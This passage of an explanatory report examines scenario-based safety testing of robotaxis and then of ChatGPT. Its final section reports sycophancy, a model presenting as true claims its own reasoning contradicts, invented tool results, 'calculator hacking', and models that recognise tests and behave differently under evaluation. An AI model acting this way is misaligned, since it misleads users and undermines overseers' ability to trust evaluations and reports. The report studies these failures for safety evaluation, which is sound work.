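The pass rate depends on the ranges as well as on the car. Suppose a car avoids a collision in exactly the cases where the formula requires it to. If testers draw closing speeds and gaps evenly from the ranges above, the car passes 81% of the tests. If they raise the largest gap from 60 to 200 metres, the same car passes 95%, because all the added cases are easy. A pass rate over a logical scenario therefore means little unless the manufacturer also reports the ranges and how it drew the values.

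The moment at which a scenario starts also matters. The formula applies once the other car reaches the lane, when it may be too late to stop. A careful driver who saw a lorry blocking the other car's path might have slowed down several seconds earlier. If the test starts at that earlier point, a crash that is excusable under the formula may count as one the automated car should have prevented. Choosing when to start is part of choosing the initial-state set, and testers can easily overlook it when a scenario's name stays the same.

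### Where scenarios come from

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios, because the events in them have happened and caused harm. But they mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, such as drifting out of lane when tired, which an automated car is unlikely to do. They are unlikely to include mistakes that an automated car might make but a person would hardly ever make, such as mistaking a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist.

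Recorded traffic contains ordinary driving too. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) describes StreetWise, a method that collects scenarios from real traffic in a database and generates tests from them. If the recordings are representative, the database can show how often other cars cut in and which gaps and speeds are common. Dangerous cut-ins will be scarce, so engineers have to extrapolate from milder ones. The recorded drivers were also reacting to human drivers and may treat a cautious driverless car differently, for example by cutting in closer because they expect it to brake.

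Experts can add events missing from recordings by working through the traffic rules or asking how each part of the system might go wrong. DGITM (2025), a report from the French transport ministry, says simple rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, are less challenging than "fuzzy" ones, such as how to merge from a side road. It says even the vaguest rules, such as the duty not to surprise other road users, have some value because they apply to so many situations. But experts can rarely say how often the events they imagine will occur, so a list of these events cannot provide a failure rate.

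Together these sources yield far more scenarios than anyone can test. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* says the number must stay manageable for road tests and even for simulation, and that having to write the scenarios into a regulation can also limit it. It also calls for a selection that represents what the system will encounter in its operational design domain (ODD). This goal is hard to reconcile with searching for failures, because a small representative sample consists almost entirely of uneventful driving.

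### What a coverage figure is a percentage of

A manufacturer may report that its scenario database has 95% coverage. The figure depends on what it divides by, and there are several possibilities:

- **Items on a list.** The team lists, say, 20 manoeuvres and 10 road conditions, and counts how many of the 200 pairs have at least one example.
- **Recorded driving.** The team measures how much of the traffic in its recordings fits one of the scenarios it has defined.
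- **Parameter ranges.** The team divides each range of a logical scenario into intervals, as Stefani and colleagues did for collision avoidance, and counts the combinations it has tested.

The same database can score very differently on these measures. A database with examples of 190 of the 200 pairs covers 95% of the list, but the ten missing pairs might account for a thousandth of all driving or a tenth of it. A database can also fit 99.9% of recorded driving and lack every fatal scenario, because such events take up almost no time.

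*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), by Erwin de Gelder and colleagues at TNO, proposes measures that compare the collected scenarios with either the operational design domain (ODD) or the driving data. The researchers tried the measures on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from drone recordings of German motorways, and found that 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions. The recordings contain no pedestrians crossing at a junction, so complete coverage of them would be little evidence of coverage for a city taxi. The paper leaves the completeness of the driving data to future research.

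International standards do not settle which measure to use. According to BSI's *Scenario evaluation and test case generation*, ISO 34505 provides criteria for evaluating test cases, including how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the requirements and the operational domain. A related framework, described in BSI's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework*, applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse. A robotaxi company that follows it must still decide for itself how to handle junctions, cyclists and passengers who open a door in traffic.

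### Why miles alone are not enough

It might seem simpler to let the cars drive and count the deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how long this would take. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A fleet with exactly that rate would drive n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to fall to 5%,

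n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three, applied to miles, gives a required test distance of about 274 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it, because the human rate includes such deaths. Driving 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

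Fleets have grown faster than that example suggests. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reported a total of nearly 200 million miles in February 2026. If nobody had died over that distance, we could say with 95% confidence that the rate was at most 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human figure. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person died. Counting that death raises the upper limit to about 2.4. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than this, but deaths alone could not show it at that mileage.

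Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries. This is good evidence about those cities and the kinds of driving Waymo did there. It does not carry over to snow or fast rural roads, where the cars had hardly driven. The software also changed over those miles.

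The European Commission has looked for still earlier signs. In a paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it tested warning measures on US recordings of ordinary drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would be rated riskier about 88% of the time. Regulators could track such measures without waiting for anyone to be hurt, but they would have to assume that close calls lead to crashes in driverless cars as they do with human drivers.

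Even a very long driving record provides little evidence about rare situations. If a situation arises once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 275 million miles will encounter it two or three times on average, with a 6% chance of never encountering it. An average can also hide who bears the risk. If automated cars reduced total deaths from 100 to 80 but increased pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, roads would be safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians. Koopman and Widen argue that acceptable safety has several dimensions, including whether risk shifts onto vulnerable people and whether the computer drives negligently. Scenario tests can examine some of these directly, for instance by checking how the car passes a school crossing, however good its overall record.

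### Who decides what is foreseeable

One objection to the wording of the UN rules is that the manufacturer decides first what is reasonably foreseeable, and it has reasons to decide narrowly. Every additional scenario costs money to test and may reveal a fault that delays the launch. Even an honest company may miss scenarios, because its engineers will find it easier to foresee the situations they have designed for. The same blind spot can therefore affect both the car and its tests.

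Supporters of the approach can reply that only the manufacturer knows the system well enough to find its weak points. A list written by regulators would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The word "reasonably" also allows an authority to reject an implausibly short list, and reports from the road should reveal what the manufacturer missed. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, treats the rules as a starting point that will need refinement, not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

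The reply is persuasive about fixed lists but less so about who should choose the scenarios. A regulator can set a minimum list and still leave the manufacturer to search for more. The European Union's 2022 rules do something like this, setting both parameters for relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept. An assessor can also keep some scenarios secret until the day of the test, which makes it hard to tune a car to them. Reports from the road are useful, but they arrive after the public has been exposed to the hazard.

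Sharing scenarios would help companies find the ones they have missed, because a situation that surprises one company may be familiar to another. In September 2026 the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information. If companies contribute the situations they failed to anticipate, the next manufacturer will find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

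End-to-end systems, a new design in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive, are harder to assess. Japan warned in October 2026 that it can be difficult to see why such a system acted as it did or to reproduce what happened, and proposed discussing whether these systems need separate requirements. An assessor who cannot see why the system acts as it does has less reason to assume that a car which handles a cut-in at 15 metres and at 25 metres will also handle one at 20.

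Disputes about whether a situation was foreseeable will often arise after a crash, when it seems obvious. A manufacturer could prepare for them by recording each scenario it considered but left out, with its reasons and the date. Investigators could then distinguish a situation nobody had imagined from one the company knew about and chose not to test.

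## What robotaxis met that their makers had not covered

After a robotaxi fails, investigators' reports and recall notices sometimes show what its maker had planned for. The maker may have left the situation out of the claimed set, included it but hardly tested it, or covered it and had the car fail anyway. Incidents don't always fit neatly into one of these groups.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

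On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in about 135 feet within its own braking limits.

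The Uber car failed to brake for the pedestrian because its software did not predict that she would cross its path. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the class changed it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted that she would stay where she was or move along her lane. It could extrapolate a pedestrian's movement only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a one-second delay, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, held back the brakes. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she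 was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber allowed testing on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within these limits. Uber also knew that people jaywalked, because its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block. It trained operators for this. The situation was inside the operational design domain (ODD), but the software's assumptions did not cover it. Such a gap can easily be missed when a domain is described by roads, speeds and weather, without listing what other people on the road may do.

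Uber changed the software to account for jaywalking, to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and to brake without the delay. It also left the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash and reported that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay is good evidence that Uber had fixed this fault, but it covers only that one crash.

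### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

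Cruise had planned for collisions. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based partly on where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this impact as a side collision and tried to leave the traffic lane. The claimed set therefore included behaviour after a collision, but the software mishandled the case of a person low on the ground in front of the car.

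After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records and simulated similar situations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company with a few cars might never see one. A fault that frequent would cause between 2 and 20 collisions over the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo had reported by February 2026.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also identifies an earlier gap. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the other car, but the software did not account for that possibility. Braking the moment she entered the Cruise car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. Some Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that other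 people's accidents are to be expected and that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to most of them.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed how it diagnoses collisions, so that the car would have stayed still in this case. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, suggests a more general precaution: waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. That would cover many kinds of impact that nobody has simulated. The software would still have to keep track of pedestrians who disappear from view, because in this crash it last classified the woman correctly 0.3 seconds before impact.

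### School buses and a software update

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the fault to this release, although the feature for avoiding obstruction was older.

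School buses were among the situations Waymo's claims covered, and its cars passed them illegally because their software had changed. Good results from the previous version would have been no evidence about the new one. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and said it believed they now handled such situations better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told regulators of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

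One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Tests of the car's software alone would not reveal this kind of failure, because the remote assistant's answer is one of the system's inputs.

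In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The problem therefore continued after November 2025, but the fix may still have helped, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before it and nearly a year had passed since. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. An unsigned blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has received no citations since March.

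### When many cars meet the same problem

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had anticipated dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

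Suppose, using invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help has to wait half an hour. Waymo had not adequately covered the scenario of a whole fleet needing help at once, and a test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies technology and law, published a commentary pointing out that robotaxis were also blocking one another. Such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. The real power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot ask for help. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo later began an update that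 gives its cars more information about regional power cuts.

Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone or it prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo again restricted freeway driving and issued a recall, and in June it began updating the software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates. Waymo's measures after Phoenix had evidently not covered the way the cars entered the lanes in California.

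Waymo also responded to a flood by narrowing the domain. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy while the company works on a permanent one. The restriction protects people only as well as Waymo can predict floods, because a car that meets an unexpected one may still fail to stop.

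### Estimating how much remains unseen

Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about k/n, where n is the number of recorded events and k is the number of types seen exactly once. This is because k of the n events would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If 40 types were seen once in 10,000 events, the chance is 0.4%. If those events came from ten million miles of driving, the fleet should meet a new type about every 250,000 miles.

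The rule assumes that traffic stays the same. Records from Phoenix in summer are little help in estimating how often a car will meet something new in Detroit in winter. Engineers also have to agree on how to sort events into types. If all construction zones count as one type, the Californian cones were not a new type of event after Phoenix.

Events that arrive in clusters can also make a type of event look more familiar than it is. A single power cut might add 500 dark traffic signals to the records. It would be better to count the power cut as one event.

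The rule estimates novelty, not danger. To estimate the remaining danger, engineers could apply it only to unsafe events, sorted by cause. The software would then also have to stay the same, because an update can make the car fail in a new way in a situation it used to handle safely.

### Many rare dangers

Fixing each failure as it appears works well if a few causes account for most of the risk. Koopman (2018) uses two examples to show how this approach could fail. In both, a fleet drives a billion miles in testing and has one unsafe surprise per million miles, or about 1,000 in total. The examples differ in how many types of surprise exist. The row for types seen exactly once is an addition to Koopman's figures.

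| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of types seen in testing | practically all | about 1% |
| Types seen exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | far more than a billion | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 types, engineers could fix about a thousand different faults and improve safety by only 1%. Koopman calls this a heavy tail. By the rule of three, any one type that did not appear in a billion miles probably occurs at most about three times per billion miles. But 99,000 such types would remain, and their combined risk could still be high.

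The Good–Turing rule can help tell which example a real fleet resembles. In the example with many types, 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their type, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type would be 99%. In the example with few types, it would be close to zero. Outsiders can't make this estimate if a company publishes its total number of surprises but not how many were the only one of their type.

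Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility, and the incidents above are mixed evidence for it. The Cruise crash was an unusual chain of events, but floods, roadworks and school buses are ordinary. The argument also assumes that each fix removes only one type of surprise. Uber's decision to keep an object's history when its class changes should help with many objects that the software misclassifies, including some that nobody has thought of, but a fix can also introduce a new fault.

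A company can also try to limit the harm from situations it has not foreseen. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a strategy of monitoring near misses and responding before a similar event causes harm. They warn that such an argument has to deal with rare events that occur together, as happened to Waymo's fleet in the power cut. In a more recent post, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but wants companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. The wrong answer in Austin and the backlog in San Francisco both support that caution.

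### What crash statistics can settle

Crash statistics are the best evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the heavy tail, which is that thousands of rare dangers together make a fleet worse than human drivers. The statistics count harm from every cause, including causes nobody has listed, so the effect would eventually show up in the fleet's total number of injuries, even if no two crashes were alike.

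Waymo's record suggests that this has not happened where its cars have driven most. In the 56.7-million-mile comparison described earlier, they had significantly fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Over that distance, a fleet with one surprise per million miles would have had about 57 surprises, and human drivers would have had about 44 injuries at the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The fleet would therefore do worse than human drivers if every surprise injured somebody, but much better if only one in ten did. In December 2025 Waymo said that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A system with a heavy tail can thus be hard to improve and still be no more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces.

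The statistics are less useful for judging dangers that have not yet caused a crash. Waymo's school bus violations caused no collisions, so they would not appear in a count of injuries, even though one car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Miles driven on ordinary days are also weak evidence of how the cars will handle an earthquake or a citywide power cut, however large the fleet is.

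Uber's record before Tempe shows the risk of relying on a short crash history. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent post beside a bicycle lane, and in the other it struck a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. Uber could not have learned from these incidents that its software made no allowance for jaywalkers, but its own operators could have told it.

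## ChatGPT: failures that release tests missed, and a test built from real conversations

A robotaxi company can describe its domain by roads, speeds and weather, but OpenAI has no such description for its chatbot, ChatGPT, because users can type whatever they like. In April 2025, 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before releasing a new version, the company has to pick some inputs to test it on. Two failures in 2025 revealed gaps in the inputs it had picked.

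### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

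OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. It ran the model on stored sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It ran safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Its own experts tried the model, and a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people rate and use them. The model did well on the stored prompts, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

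None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The stored prompts evidently included too few conversations where a user describes a plan or a grievance and flattery could do harm. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this use.

The A/B test also failed, and missing prompts don't explain why, because its inputs came from real users and were about as representative as test inputs can be. But OpenAI judged the results by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The same update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the test judged the model partly by reactions it had been trained to elicit from users. A good result was therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

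After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

### Safeguards that weakened as conversations grew

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reported that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. The model may correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that OpenAI had trained it not to give.

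Conversation length matters because a language model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, each time it answers. This makes a conversation a closed loop, and a test with one message and one answer checks only the first step.

OpenAI then built a new test set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and selected because a model was likely to fail in them. This suggests that its earlier tests had contained too few such conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models stayed above 95% reliability in longer conversations. OpenAI also added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

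OpenAI had looked for hard cases, so the 95% does not estimate reliability in everyday use. It had good reason to look for them, because by its own estimate about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and a random sample of 10,000 would include about five. It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

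A single conversation can also be too small a test input. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless in one conversation when related warning signs appeared in another. ChatGPT now keeps short notes on such signs for a limited time, and OpenAI tests how the model responds across several conversations. Test inputs that cover this danger have to include part of a person's history, which makes realistic inputs much harder to collect.

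### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In both cases OpenAI added tests for a failure it already knew about. Such tests do little to find the next failure, and they don't show how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, present a method that OpenAI developed for these two purposes. It takes its inputs from records of real use:

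1. Remove identifying information from recent conversations with the current model, and draw user messages from them uniformly at random.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Search these answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour. Then fix the instructions for recognising each kind, and have a grading model count how often it occurs.
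5. If the company releases the new model, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user asked for a recipe, then how to double it, then whether the dish was safe for somebody with a nut allergy. If the draw picks the last message, the new model receives all three questions and the old model's first two answers, and writes the third answer. If the graders find 30 cases of a particular misbehaviour in 200,000 such answers, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

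Uniform sampling keeps the prefixes in the same proportions as in real use, so testers don't have to guess what people will type. The claim covers the distribution of conversations with the old model. The forecast holds for the new model only if people use it in much the same way.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's results.

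The team compared its forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models had answered badly. OpenAI made this set difficult on purpose and warns that its error rates do not represent average use.

### Fixing the forecasts before seeing the outcome

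The team forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. Researchers who already know the outcome can adjust a method until it fits, even without meaning to. For GPT-5.4, the team therefore publicly registered its forecasts and the rules for scoring them against real conversations from one to three weeks after release.

The team registered a first version of its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, with GPT-5.4 already in use, it replaced them after making the simulation more realistic. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. OpenAI's June announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the revised forecasts simply as pre-registered.

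After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and somebody had entered the previous rate for one behaviour as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The table shows the p-value at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no real advantage.

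| Version of the analysis | Against last time's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The advantage over Challenging Prompts is less certain than April's 0.006 suggests, and the paper warns against treating the final figure as confirmation. Readers can judge this from the earlier versions, which are on record. OpenAI also estimated rates of forbidden content on realistic traffic before releasing a later model, GPT-5.5.

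### What the simulation predicted well and badly

A developer deciding on a release may mainly want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For forbidden content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. The models had given no bad answers to the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero and could not show a change. Without those three cases, the comparison is nine out of ten against seven out of ten. A fixed test set does have this weakness, but the changes in extremism also rest on very few conversations, since a rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four answers in 200,000.

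Predicting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's announcement gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so half of the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 or less. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as last time (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less, where last time's rate was already a close estimate. The developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much, so the simulation's better results in those categories are less useful than they look.

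The following rates, per 100,000 answers, show how much the forecasts varied in quality:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
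| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods, the team used the negative log-likelihood,

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)),

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases found in N real answers. The score is lower the less surprising the forecast makes the real count. Errors about common behaviours usually weigh most. Without the first row of the table, the simulation would have beaten the assumption that nothing changes. Without the second, its deficit would have been about two and a half times as large. A single release with 20 categories therefore can't settle which method is better in general.

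In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found in retrospect that its automated search would have caught it before release. This supports the method, though the evidence comes from one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated the same behaviour 21-fold. At a million answers a day, it would have predicted 17 cases a day when the actual number was 352.

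Such an error can arise because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation's conditions differ from those of real use. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is 10, the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations is 20, and the real rate is 15. The change in conversations then causes a twofold underestimate, and the simulated conditions cause a 1.33-fold overestimate. The two partly cancel, leaving a 1.5-fold underestimate.

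In the study, the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If those conditions had been simulated perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, and has since corrected this. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will write. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart, and a bigger change of model might alter the conversations much more.

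Rates also drifted while the same model stayed in service. The typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of it. The team now suggests using the most recent conversations.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that an input is a test. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result holds only for inputs that look like tests, and the guarantee covers fewer inputs than the tester thinks. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the inputs it takes for tests and on 1% of all others. A set of tests it recognises would show a failure rate of 0.1%. If only 5% of real inputs look like tests, the failure rate in use is 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1%, or nearly 1%. Adding more recognisable tests would not reveal the difference.

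Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable traditional tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It marked 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. According to OpenAI, it marked 5.1% of the records from simulated deployment as tests. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

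A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not do so while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. Such statements appeared in 1.2–26.8% of cases in tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of cases in real use.

An independent study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, 24 of them did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.819 in earlier work. Much of the models' ability depended on the prompts' format. When prompts separated benchmark style from the purpose of the request, the best score fell to 0.622, and some of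 the stronger models fell to about chance.

The researchers also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. But calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Most combinations of model and framing showed no significant effect.

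A recognisable test can therefore mislead in either direction, because a model may behave better when it expects a grader or worse when it takes the situation for fiction. Nayan and colleagues call test scores optimistic upper bounds on safety, but their result for hypothetical requests suggests that scores can also understate it. Their models were fairly small, so the effects may differ in size for ChatGPT.

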